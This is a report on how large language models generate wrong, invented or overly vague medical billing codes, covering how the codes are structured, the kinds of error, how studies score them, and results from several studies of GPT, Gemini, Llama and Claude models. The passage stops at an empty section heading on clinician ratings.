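# Invented and Misstated Details in Medical Billing Codes Written by Large Language Models

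## How a patient record becomes a billing code, and how a code can be wrong

Medical coding is the work of turning what clinicians write about a patient into standard codes. American hospitals need the codes to bill insurers, and epidemiologists use them to count diseases. Because coding takes a lot of trained labor, hospitals and software companies have tried to pass part of it to large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and similar products. In early tests in 2023 and 2024, researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often wrote codes that did not exist, codes less specific than the correct ones, and codes stating details that nobody had recorded. Both models and their scores are now out of date, but codes can still go wrong in the same ways because these errors follow from how the codes are built.

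### From the record to the bill

Specially trained hospital staff called coders assign the billing codes. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (Falis, Gema and colleagues, 2024) points out that this work takes staff time that could go to patient care. A coder reads the doctors' notes, the operation report, the laboratory results and the discharge summary, which a doctor writes to sum up the stay when the patient leaves. Federal law requires coders to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). The guidelines instruct coders to review the entire record.

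Under these rules, a coder can assign a code for a diagnosis only if the patient's doctor, or another practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis, has stated that the patient has it. The coder therefore cannot code anemia from a low hemoglobin value on a lab sheet alone. Other clinicians can supply a few details, such as which side of the body a condition affects. If documents conflict, the coder has to ask the doctor.

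Diagnosis codes come from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The edition in force since October 1, 2026 has 74,879 codes, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. Doctors and outpatient departments bill for procedures with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association maintains. A CPT code has five characters, usually all digits, which have no individual meanings. For example, 27487 stands for replacing both main parts of an existing artificial knee, and a separate two-letter modifier, LT or RT, gives the side. For procedures on inpatients, hospitals use a third list, ICD-10-PCS, which has 79,256 codes according to ACDIS's *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*.

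Insurers mostly pay for an inpatient stay as a whole rather than item by item. The codes place the stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a payment class that depends on the principal diagnosis (the condition chiefly responsible for the admission), the procedures, and the secondary diagnoses (the patient's other conditions that affect the stay). A secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication or comorbidity can move the stay into a higher-severity tier, according to *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurance claims. Higher tiers pay more because sicker patients should need more care. A single extra code can therefore raise the price of a stay even when the doctors did nothing different, and the hospital is legally responsible for the claims it submits.

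### T84.033A, character by character

When a patient's artificial left knee has worked loose, the ICD-10-CM code is T84.033A, "mechanical loosening of internal left knee prosthetic joint, initial encounter". ICD-10-CM codes have three to seven characters, and the first three name a category. T84 covers complications of orthopedic devices, implants and grafts inside the body. The lookup site Coding Ahead lists T84.0, mechanical complications of a joint prosthesis, under T84, and T84.03, mechanical loosening, under T84.0. The sixth character identifies the joint and the side, and the seventh gives the stage of care.

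CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v40.0 Definitions Manual*, the document that sorts codes into DRGs, lists the neighboring codes as they stood in fiscal 2023. Changing one character at a time gives these results:

| Change | New string | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth character, 0 to 1 | T84.133A | None: no such code |
| Fifth character, 3 to 2 | T84.023A | Instability of the left knee prosthesis |
| Sixth character, 3 to 2 | T84.032A | Loosening of the right knee prosthesis |
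| Sixth character, 3 to 1 | T84.031A | Loosening of the left hip prosthesis |
| Seventh character, A to D | T84.033D | Loosening of the left knee prosthesis, subsequent encounter |

Four of the five slips produce a valid code that asserts a different clinical fact, and nothing about the string gives the slip away.

The change from A to D affects payment, even though it looks the mildest. When T84.033A is the principal diagnosis, the stay falls in the musculoskeletal branch of the DRG system, while CMS puts T84.033D under aftercare, in a different branch. For fractures, CMS and NCHS reserve the subsequent-care characters for patients who have completed active treatment and are getting routine care while the bone heals, so "initial encounter" does not simply mean a first visit. The right letter depends on the phase of treatment, which the coder has to work out from the record.

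The same digit can also mean different things in different codes. In T84.033A, "left knee" is a 3 in the sixth place. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* lists an infected left knee prosthesis as T84.54XA. There, "left knee" is a 4 in the fifth place, and an X fills the empty sixth place so that the A stays seventh. In Z96.652, for a patient who has an artificial left knee, "left" is a 2, the digit that means the right knee in T84.032A. Codes also differ by country. T84.05 is the American heading for bone loss around a joint prosthesis, but *ICD-Code T84.05*, on the German government's health portal, gives it as a mechanical complication of a knee prosthesis. So a person who knows the general pattern well can still write a correctly formatted code that is wrong. Under the guidelines, coders look up the term in an alphabetical index and then verify the code in the full list,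 called the Tabular List.

By default, a language model writes billing codes without consulting the official list. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model reads a note and generates its codes as text, one fragment at a time, with each fragment a likely continuation of the text before it. Someone can supply the list, for instance through retrieval, which means searching the list and putting the results in the model's prompt. Older coding programs scored every entry in a fixed list, so they could pick the wrong code but could not write one from outside the list.

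### Kinds of error

The table sorts the possible errors by what is wrong with the code. Its examples use T84.033A and E11.51, the code for type 2 diabetes with peripheral angiopathy (blood vessel disease, typically in the legs) without gangrene.

| Error | Definition | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent code | A string that looks like a code but is in no official list | T84.034A: no loosening code has a 4 in the sixth place | Code table |
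| Nonbillable code | A real code too general for a claim | T84.03, which names neither a joint nor a stage of care | Code table |
| Overgeneral code | A real code, true of the patient, that leaves out recorded detail | T84.039A, loosening of an unspecified joint, when the surgeon wrote "left knee" | Patient record |
| Fabricated specificity | A code stating a detail that the source text does not give | E11.51 when the text mentions only type 2 diabetes | Patient record |
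| Unsupported code | A real code for a condition or procedure that the record does not establish | T84.033A when the surgeon suspected loosening and ruled it out | Patient record |
| Omission | No code for a condition that the record establishes and the bill should report | E11.51 missing although the doctor documented the diabetes and the vessel disease | Patient record |

Some papers call a nonexistent code a fabricated code, a term easily confused with fabricated specificity, which means using a real code that includes an invented detail. A right-knee code on a left-knee record is an unsupported code because the record does not establish any loosening in the right knee.

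Software can catch nonexistent and nonbillable codes before anyone opens the record. Unbound Medicine's *T84.0* (2026), for example, carries a "Non-Billable" flag. The software needs the current code list, because the October 2026 edition added 190 codes and removed 30. Checking against the list can't catch a valid code that is wrong for the patient, such as the diabetes code E11.51 for someone who has never had diabetes, or a code that is missing.

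Reading the record does not always settle the matter quickly, either. Suppose a note says only "loose knee prosthesis". CMS and NCHS allow the "unspecified" code for an unrecorded side, but only rarely, when the rest of the record does not identify the side and the coder cannot get clarification. The loosening codes cover the right and left hip, the right and left knee, another joint, and an unspecified joint, but not a knee of unspecified side. The closest accurate code is therefore T84.039A, which records neither the knee nor the side. A person may be tempted to write T84.033A, the code for the left knee, because it looks more complete and will be right about half the time. A program that produces likely text can easily make the same mistake.

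A reviewer can also mistake a correct code for an invented one. Say one note lists type 2 diabetes, another lists peripheral angiopathy, and no doctor has connected the two. E11.51 is the correct code, although a reviewer might think it was invented because it asserts that connection. Where the classification joins two conditions with the word "with", it presumes that one causes the other, and coders must report them as related unless the record clearly says otherwise or another guideline requires a documented link. A reviewer therefore needs the coding rules as well as the record to judge whether a code is fabricated.

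### How researchers score a set of codes

Having experts reread every record is expensive, so most researchers instead compare a model's output with reference codes, usually the ones the hospital billed. Much of the data comes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public research collections of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Wang and colleagues use older ICD-9-CM codes with MIMIC-III and current ICD-10-CM codes with MIMIC-IV. A typical stay has many codes; the MIMIC-IV test set in Falis and colleagues averages about 16 per document (124,518 codes across 7,851 documents).

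When models are tested on one code at a time, the obvious score is the exact match rate, the share of outputs identical to the reference code. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York used it when they asked models for the code matching a description. It is too coarse for a whole record, because a set of 16 codes will seldom match in full.

Researchers score sets of codes using precision, recall and F1. For example, a hypothetical patient has a loose left knee prosthesis replaced, and the hospital bills five codes: T84.033A, E11.51, I10 (high blood pressure), E03.9 (underactive thyroid) and Z96.651 (a working artificial right knee). A model outputs six codes, three of which match (T84.033A, I10 and E03.9). The other three are Z96.659 (an artificial knee, side unspecified), D62 (anemia from acute blood loss, which no doctor diagnosed) and T84.034A, which does not exist.

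- Precision is the share of proposed codes that are in the reference set: 3/6, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of reference codes that the model proposed: 3/5, or 60%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55%.

These measures do not account for how serious an error is. Z96.659 is true of the patient but vague, while D62 is an unsupported diagnosis of the kind that can move a stay into a better-paid tier. Yet the vague code lowers the model's scores more, because it counts as a wrong proposal and the precise code it should have been counts as a miss. D62 lowers only precision. Falis and colleagues also use hierarchical scores, which give partial credit when a wrong code shares a heading with the right one, as Z96.659 and Z96.651 do.

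Wang and colleagues discard malformed and invalid codes before scoring, so nonexistent codes don't count against the model. In the example, this removes T84.034A and raises precision to 3/5 and F1 to 60%. The rule is fair for a system that will be used with a code table, but a good score under it is not evidence that the model rarely invents codes.

Scores over thousands of records also depend on how they are averaged. A micro-average pools every code in every record, so codes for common conditions such as high blood pressure dominate the score. A macro-average scores each distinct code separately and averages the results, which gives a code that appears twice the same weight as one that appears ten thousand times. Most codes are rare. In the training data of Falis and colleagues, 15,300 of the 25,230 distinct codes appear five times or fewer. The choice of average can halve a score. In the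 comparison by Wang and colleagues, PLM-ICD, one of the older programs that score a fixed list of codes, reached a micro-averaged F1 of 59.7% and a macro-averaged F1 of 28.3% on the full MIMIC-III code set.

All of these figures are calculated as if the reference codes were correct, but those codes are an imperfect standard. The hospital's coders could search the whole record, while automatic coding usually starts from the discharge summary alone. If a coder found a detail in a nursing note, a model that doesn't report it is marked as omitting it, even when the summary doesn't mention it. If the hospital billed a code that the record does not support, a model that correctly leaves it out scores lower on recall.

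## Tests that ask a model for the code matching a description

The simplest way to test a language model's recall of billing codes is to give it a code's official description and ask for the code. Given "mechanical loosening of internal left knee prosthetic joint, initial encounter", the model should answer T84.033A. The description contains every detail that the code expresses, so the model doesn't have to read a patient record or judge a diagnosis. If it answers with a code that specifies the right knee or an infection, the model has introduced that detail itself. A program can score the answers by comparing them with the official codes, so researchers can test thousands of codes without paying an expert to read records.

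This is easier than a coder's job in one respect, since doctors do not write in the official wording. But it is also harder, because the models in these tests had to produce codes from memory, while coders look them up.

### A first trial with 300 codes

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2023), at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, ran this test on a small scale in *Assessing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Generating International Classification of Diseases Billing Codes*. They drew 100 codes at random from each of three official lists: ICD-9-CM, ICD-10-CM and ICD-10-PCS, which covers inpatient procedures. They entered the descriptions into the public ChatGPT interface ten at a time and asked for the matching codes in a table.

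GPT-4 gave the right code for 22 of the ICD-9-CM descriptions, 13 of the ICD-10-CM descriptions and none of the ICD-10-PCS descriptions. GPT-3.5 got 10, 5 and none right. (The abstract gives GPT-3.5's ICD-10-CM score as 10%, but the results section and its table both give 5%.) On ICD-10-CM, GPT-4 wrote 20 codes that do not exist and GPT-3.5 wrote 28. On ICD-10-PCS, GPT-4 wrote 61 and GPT-3.5 wrote 70.

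Two physicians in the group then compared the meanings of the wrong and right answers. They found a meaningful similarity in 60 of GPT-4's 87 wrong ICD-10-CM answers, and 23 of the 87 were within one character of the correct code. The wrong billable codes typically had errors in specific features such as the type of injury, the side of the body or a complication. Nearly all the valid codes had the right final letter for an initial or subsequent encounter, which the description states in words.

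A hundred codes is a small sample, and a random draw from the official list consists mostly of codes that hospitals rarely use. The group's next test was much larger and drew its codes from a hospital system's records.

### The full study

For *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, published in NEJM AI, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) collected every distinct primary billing code that appeared in the Mount Sinai Health System's electronic records over 12 months for each coding system: 7,697 ICD-9-CM codes from the year to September 2015, and 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes and 3,673 CPT codes from the year to September 2023. The earlier year was the last covered by a federal list of ICD-9-CM codes. For each code, the researchers took the preferred description from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database that links medical vocabularies.

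The researchers put each description into a standard prompt that asked for the matching code, and sent it to eight models on December 26 and 27, 2023. Six were the March, June and November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The other two were Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama2-70b Chat. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to a low 0.2. They also tried settings up to 1.0 on 100 codes and saw no meaningful difference in accuracy.

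The exact match rates, using the November versions of the OpenAI models, were as follows.

| Model | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama2-70b Chat | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

No model got half the codes right in any system. ICD-10-CM was the hardest for every model except Llama2, which did badly everywhere. The newer versions of the OpenAI models did better than the older ones. GPT-4, for example, went from 27.5% on ICD-10-CM in its March version to 33.9% in its November version. On CPT, both OpenAI models did slightly worse in June before improving in November. These scores are from models available at the end of 2023, and that rate of change is one reason not to treat the scores as estimates for current models.

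### What the wrong answers were

Soroush and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into nonexistent codes, nonbillable codes and real, billable codes that did not match the description. The percentages they report for these categories are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers. On ICD-10-CM, 65.8% of GPT-4's answers were wrong, and 18.5% of those wrong answers were nonexistent codes. Nonexistent codes therefore made up 65.8% × 18.5%, or about 12%, of all its ICD-10-CM answers. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives 81.7% × 17.3%, or about 14%.

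Doing the same for the other categories gives a breakdown of all the answers. Some columns miss 100% by a point because of rounding.

| Share of all answers | GPT-4, ICD-10-CM | GPT-3.5, ICD-10-CM | GPT-4, ICD-9-CM | GPT-3.5, ICD-9-CM | GPT-4, CPT | GPT-3.5, CPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right code | 34% | 18% | 46% | 29% | 50% | 32% |
| Wrong, but real and billable | 45% | 59% | 47% | 64% | 47% | 64% |
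| Nonbillable | 8% | 8% | 5% | 5% | none | none |
| Nonexistent | 12% | 14% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The nonbillable row is empty for CPT because all CPT codes are billable.

Most of the wrong answers were therefore real codes that an insurer's software would accept as valid. If a hospital had checked GPT-4's ICD-10-CM answers against a code table and discarded the nonexistent and nonbillable codes, it would have removed about a fifth of the answers. Only about 43% of the remaining answers would have been right, and for GPT-3.5 only about 24%. Nonexistent codes are the most striking failure, but they were a smaller problem than incorrect real codes and easier to fix.

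The choice of denominator also explains an apparent contradiction in the paper. In their discussion, Soroush and colleagues write that GPT-4 had the lowest rate of nonexistent codes across the entire dataset. As a share of wrong answers, this is true only for ICD-9-CM. GPT-3.5 has a slightly lower rate for ICD-10-CM (17.3% against 18.5%) and an only marginally lower one for CPT. As a share of all answers, the statement is true for all three systems, because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes. The text also misstates Gemini Pro's rate of nonbillable ICD-9-CM codes as 11.1%, which is its rate of nonexistent codes in the table. The table's nonbillable figure is 19.1%, so the tables are the better source for numbers.

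The errors tended to begin after the three characters that name the category. Among GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers, 42% matched the correct code for only the first three characters, and another 44% matched for more than three. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 45% and 25%. For the loose knee prosthesis, an answer of this kind would start correctly with T84 but then give the wrong complication, joint, side or stage of care. Only 65% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 57% of GPT-3.5's had the correct number of characters.

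Some errors look less like near misses because the models repeated the same wrong codes. GPT-3.5's wrong ICD-10-CM codes recurred 94 times on average, compared with about 4 times for GPT-4. For nearly all the models, the most repeated CPT code was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins. The researchers found no pattern that explained why some codes recurred.

A smaller study gives a better view of individual mistakes. Kwan, Chen and Cheung (2026), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Medical Coding*, repeated the description test in June 2024 with GPT-3.5-turbo and 100 ICD-10-CM codes, which they drew at random from the official list. The model alone got 6% right. (They were mainly interested in what happens when the model can search the list first.) They printed a selection of the answers, and looking these up shows how far a real code can depart from the text:

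- For an "unspecified" follicular lymphoma in the lymph nodes of the armpit and arm, GPT-3.5 answered C82.11. That code means a grade II lymphoma in the lymph nodes of the head, face and neck.
- For an "other specified" open fracture of the right hip socket, it answered S32.431B, a displaced fracture of the socket's anterior column.
- For a bruised and torn brain with more than 24 hours of unconsciousness, it answered S06.9X0A, an unspecified injury inside the skull without loss of consciousness.

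The lymphoma answer specifies a grade that the description doesn't give, which is fabricated specificity, and it also puts the disease in the wrong part of the body. The fracture answer correctly gives the side, the stage of care and the fact that the fracture was open, which makes the invented detail hard to notice. The brain injury answer is vaguer than the description about the injury and contradicts it about consciousness. One code can therefore contain two kinds of error, and scoring it only as "wrong" doesn't distinguish them.

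### Vague codes and equivalent codes

Two of the Mount Sinai physicians graded a sample by hand to separate harmless misses from serious ones. They used CodeSTS, their adaptation of an existing scale for comparing medical sentences. It runs from 0 to 5 based on how closely the model's code matches the original description in meaning. An average score of 4 or more counted as equivalent, and a score between 3 and 4 counted as correct but generalized, which corresponds to an overgeneral code.

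The two physicians drew 220 codes from each coding system, giving frequently used codes a higher chance of selection. In each set, they scored 20 together to settle the rules for judging how close two codes were, and scored the other 200 separately. Their separate scores agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.54 for ICD-9-CM, 0.60 for ICD-10-CM and 0.46 for CPT. Automatic measures of text similarity agreed too poorly with the physicians' scores to replace them.

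GPT-3.5 had the greatest tendency to give codes that were correct but too general. These made up 29.9% of its wrong answers in the sample on ICD-9-CM and 18.5% on ICD-10-CM, compared with 18.6% and 13.0% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had the highest share of equivalent codes among its wrong answers, at 7.0% on ICD-9-CM and 10.9% on ICD-10-CM, compared with 3.0% and 4.9% for GPT-3.5.

These percentages come from small numbers. GPT-4 had only 43 wrong ICD-9-CM answers and 46 wrong ICD-10-CM answers in the sample, of which three and five were equivalent codes. GPT-3.5 had two and four, so GPT-4's apparent tendency to give equivalent codes rests on one extra code in each system. The evidence that GPT-3.5 tends to give overgeneral codes is stronger. It gave 20 in ICD-9-CM and 15 in ICD-10-CM, compared with 8 and 6 for GPT-4.

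Mount Sinai's press release *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) gives an example of each kind. For the ICD-9-CM description "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction", GPT-4 produced a code for "nodular prostate". The release classifies this as conveying the correct meaning, though a strict coder would call it overgeneral because it omits the absence of urinary obstruction. For "unspecified adverse effect of anesthesia", GPT-3.5 produced "other specified adverse effects, not elsewhere classified", which the release classifies as accurate but more general. The code is vaguer because it doesn't mention anesthesia. But "other specified" in a code title normally means that the record names a particular condition that has no separate code, whereas this description is of an unspecified effect. It is not always clear whether a code is vague or false, which may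 partly explain why the two physicians disagreed so often.

Both models still made many errors even if near misses are counted as correct. Of GPT-4's 46 wrong ICD-10-CM answers in the sample, 5 were equivalent to the right code, 6 were overgeneral and 7 did not exist. The remaining 28, or 14% of all 200 answers, were real codes that the physicians rated as further from the right meaning. GPT-3.5 gave 52 such codes, or 26%.

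### Common codes and rare codes

GPT-4 got 75.5% of the ICD-10-CM codes exactly right in the hand-graded sample and 33.9% on the full list. The model version, prompt and task were the same, and only the mix of codes differed.

| Exact match rate | GPT-4, full list | GPT-4, weighted sample | GPT-3.5, full list | GPT-3.5, weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 45.9% | 78.5% | 28.9% | 66.5% |
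| ICD-10-CM | 33.9% | 75.5% | 18.2% | 59.0% |
| CPT | 49.8% | 83.5% | 31.9% | 63.0% |

Each distinct code counts once in the full list, as in a macro-average. Half of the ICD-10-CM codes appeared nine times or fewer in the year, while the most common one appeared 140,560 times. In the weighted sample, more frequently used codes were more likely to be selected, and the median code had appeared 1,735 times. The models were much better at common codes, so they scored higher on the sample than on the full list. Soroush and colleagues found that exact match rates were generally higher for more frequent codes, shorter codes and codes with shorter descriptions. They suspect that common codes also appear more often in the models' training text.

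Much of the spread between studies probably also comes from how rare the tested codes are. When the Mount Sinai group drew codes at random from the official ICD-10-CM list, including codes their own hospitals might never use, GPT-3.5 got 5% right. Kwan and colleagues also drew codes at random from the official list and measured 6% accuracy.

The weighted figure is more relevant to a hospital's daily work. Given their descriptions, GPT-4 would correctly recall closer to three in four of the codes a hospital uses each day than one in three. With 200 codes in the sample, the 95% confidence interval is 69.5% to 81.5%. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the sample included each code only once and so still gave the most common codes less weight than they have in practice. Nonexistent codes made up 3.5% of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM answers in the sample, compared with 12% on the full list.

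Still, 75.5% is a poor rate for a bill. A hospital stay in the MIMIC-IV test data has about 16 codes. If each had an independent 75.5% chance of being right, all of them would be right in about one stay in 90. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent. The full-list figure also matters because it indicates how the models handle unusual patients. A coder who is tired or new to the job is most likely to rely on software for the codes that the models knew least well.

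### What the test left out

Soroush and colleagues gave the models only the description and a standard prompt. They did not let the models search a code list or use other software tools, and they did no fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). They also did not try more elaborate prompting methods, although they mention that for some descriptions no rewording of the prompt produced the right code. They did not use any patient notes. Access to a code list should raise the scores, while real notes should lower them because they contain abbreviations and scattered facts. Mount Sinai also cautions in its release that performance in real settings could be worse.

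The test therefore measures one part of coding, how well the model remembers which code matches which meaning. The researchers concluded that models in their base form were unsuitable for coding, and the results support that conclusion for a model working from memory alone. The test did not cover commercial coding products in which the model looks codes up.

### Translating codes between countries

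A Canadian test of GPT-4 found a similar gap between the category and the details. In *Automated Translation of Chronic Disease Diagnosis Codes*, Hsu, Chisholm and colleagues (2024) asked the model to translate 1,272 codes from ICD-10-CA, Canada's version of ICD-10, into ICD-9-CM. The codes were those of the Elixhauser Comorbidity Index, a list of chronic conditions that researchers use to adjust for how ill patients are. Researchers need these translations for studies that span several years or countries, and making them by hand takes clinical expertise. The team tried eight prompts, ran each three times, and checked the answers against a conversion table from the Canadian Institute for Health Information.

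GPT-4 gave the correct code 40.8% of the time when told to act as a medical coding specialist, and 41.4% when asked to justify its choice. It did better, at 47.5%, when the prompt included the condition's name with the Canadian code. The model then no longer had to work out what the code meant, which made the task close to the Mount Sinai one. Combining all three techniques gave the best result, 48.6%. When the researchers cut the codes to their first three digits, the same prompt scored 84.3%.

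GPT-4 usually found the right disease category but missed the exact code in more than a third of all cases. Some of those misses may be defensible, because two classifications do not always divide a disease the same way and the conversion table gives only one answer. The overall scores had standard deviations of about one percentage point or less across runs, so random variation between runs does not explain the result.

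A looser version of the task produced more nonexistent codes. Tekumalla and Banda (2024), in *Towards automated phenotype definition extraction using large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only the name of a condition and asked for all the codes needed to identify patients with it in a database. Across ten conditions, GPT-3.5 hallucinated an average of 38% of its codes and GPT-4 hallucinated 32%. The rates were zero for some conditions, but reached 83% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for GPT-4 on the worst. The models did better on conditions with a large literature, such as type 2 diabetes, which fits the Mount Sinai finding on common codes. Ten conditions are too few to put much weight on the averages.

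### Later models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced their models several times since 2023, but nobody appears to have published results of the Mount Sinai test for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest repeat, which used small models. They were given ICD-10-CM descriptions and asked for the codes. Before any extra training, GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, got 3.35% right, and three of Meta's smaller Llama models got less than 1%. The test drew on the complete official list, where most codes are rare, so GPT-4o mini's score is more comparable to the 5% and 6% that GPT-3.5 got on random draws than to the 18.2% GPT-3.5 got on Mount Sinai's codes. These results don't show how well the large models of the same period would do.

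Newer benchmarks test related skills. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes MedConceptsQA, in which the model picks the correct answer from several codes or descriptions. Recognizing the right answer among real codes is easier than producing it, and the model has no chance to invent a code. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026), a leaderboard for medical billing, with 63.57% on November 19, 2026, but that score measures billing support more broadly rather than recall of codes from their descriptions.

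Researchers have run similar tests on other medical vocabularies. One is the Human Phenotype Ontology, a list of the signs and symptoms of disease that gives each entry an arbitrary number. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) cites a result in which GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, matched only 8% of the terms to their numbers.

The most recent evidence concerns SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that hospitals use inside patient records, not on bills. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave three models discharge summaries with the relevant phrases already marked and asked for the SNOMED CT code of each phrase. The results, for a test set of 68 summaries with about 24,000 marked phrases, were:

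| Model | Nonexistent codes | Correct codes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 38.8% |

All three models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, but they still wrote a nonexistent code about once in every five to seven answers. The nonexistent codes nearly disappeared when the researchers had the models choose from a short list of search results. The accuracy column needs some caution because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival product. They also used a commercial language engine to add to the answer key, which they acknowledge biases the comparison in favor of their own system. The count of nonexistent codes depends only on the official SNOMED CT release, not on the answer key.

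These rates can't be assumed to hold for billing codes. A SNOMED CT code is a long number whose digits do not describe the disease, whereas an ICD-10-CM code has a structure that a model can partly learn, and ICD codes may well be more common in public text. Rarity also mattered less for SNOMED CT. Born and colleagues found that models gave nonexistent codes only slightly more often for rare concepts than for common ones, with a correlation of −0.04, while in the Mount Sinai data the frequency of a code had a large effect on whether the model got it right. The SNOMED CT results do show that models released well after GPT-4 could still invent medical codes at a substantial rate when they worked from memory.

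## Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on whole patient records

A discharge summary mentions many more conditions than belong on the bill, so a coder has to decide which ones to code before looking up any codes. Suppose a summary for a patient with a loose left knee prosthesis also says that the knee was painful, that the surgeon found no infection, that a shadow on the chest X-ray turned out not to be pneumonia, that the patient's mother had breast cancer, and that the patient takes metformin. The pain needs no code of its own because the loosening explains it. The patient never had an infection or pneumonia. The mother's cancer justifies at most a code for family history. Metformin is a diabetes drug, but neither a prescription nor a lab value is a diagnosis. A model that treated every medical term as a billable condition would get most of these codes wrong even if it knew the code list perfectly.

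### GPT-3.5 on real discharge summaries

Falis and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the 7,851 summaries in their MIMIC-IV test set. They told the model to act as a clinician, assign ICD-10 diagnosis codes to the note, and return each diagnosis with its code. They used the June 2023 version with all randomness settings at zero, and gave it no code list or worked examples. They compared it with LAAT, one of the older fixed-list programs, which they had trained on 110,442 coded summaries from the same hospital.

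| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Codes proposed per reference code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, real summaries | 9.5% | 33.5% | 14.8% | 3.5 |
| LAAT, real summaries | 60.4% | 54.5% | 57.3% | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, summaries it wrote itself | 59.1% | 40.7% | 48.2% | 0.7 |

The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of proposed codes divided by the number of reference codes, because both measures count the same correct codes. A real summary had about 16 reference codes, so GPT-3.5 proposed about 56 per summary and got about 5 right. A coder using this output as a draft would have to delete about 50 codes and then find the 10 or 11 that were missing.

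The test somewhat understates the model's performance, for two reasons. The prompt asked only for diagnoses, while the codes attached to MIMIC-IV summaries also include procedures. This would lower recall, but it can't explain the low precision. Some of the unmatched codes may also have been correct for the patient, since the reference codes include only what the hospital chose to record. Neither reason comes close to explaining a gap of more than 40 points in F1. Falis and colleagues don't report how many codes were nonexistent, so their scores don't separate invented codes from real ones that were wrong for the patient.

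### Codes from the wrong family

The hierarchical scores give partial credit for codes under the right heading, so they show roughly how far off the wrong codes were. Precision rose only from 9.5% to 10.6% with partial credit. It would have risen much more if most of the wrong codes had been near misses, such as a right-knee code for a left knee. Falis and colleagues conclude that the wrong codes were more likely to come from outside the right family, the group of codes that share the same first three characters. Recall rose more, from 33.5% to 44.9%, so for some of the missed codes GPT-3.5 had written another code under the same heading. But these near misses were a small part of the 50 or so wrong codes per summary.

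In the Mount Sinai test, by contrast, most wrong answers started with the right three characters, because the description already named the condition to code. These errors are also easier to fix. A coder who sees a right-knee code on a left-knee record can find the correct code a line or two down the code list. A code from another family stands for a different condition, so the coder has to check the record to see whether the patient has it.

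### Summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote itself

For the third test in the table, Falis and colleagues started from codes instead of notes. They took the code lists of real MIMIC-IV patients with rare diagnoses, altered them slightly, and gave GPT-3.5 the official descriptions of the conditions and procedures. They asked the model for a discharge summary with no codes in the main text and, at the end, a list of the diagnoses and procedures with their codes. GPT-3.5 wrote 9,606 summaries.

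This test resembles the Mount Sinai test, because the official descriptions were still in the prompt when the model wrote the codes. GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 48.2%, more than three times its score on real summaries. It had to produce codes from memory in both cases, so poor memory for codes cannot fully explain the low score on real summaries. There, it also had to recognize conditions in doctors' wording and leave out those that should not be coded. Failure to leave out conditions probably lowered the score more, because recall was only 7 points lower on real summaries, while precision fell from 59.1% to 9.5%.

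The real and synthetic summaries are not directly comparable, however. The researchers deliberately filled the synthetic summaries with rare codes, which are harder to recall, while real summaries contain many common ones. A model that proposes 56 codes will also match more of the correct ones simply because it proposes so many. Both factors raise its recall on real summaries. Its precision on synthetic summaries, in contrast, may be too low. The prompt asked for a social and family history, and the researchers think this may have led the model to introduce conditions such as substance abuse and then code them.

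The synthetic summaries were meant as training material for older programs, which had too few examples of rare codes to learn from. Falis and colleagues added them to the real summaries and retrained three such programs. Overall F1 fell by 0.1 to 1 point, but macro-averaged F1 on the 114 rare codes that the researchers had targeted rose for all three programs, in one case from 13.9% to 17.7%. One program correctly assigned a jaw fracture code, S02.63XA, that was absent from its real training data. The summaries could therefore be useful for training, although the next part of the study showed that they were poor medical documents.

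### Four clinicians rate the summaries

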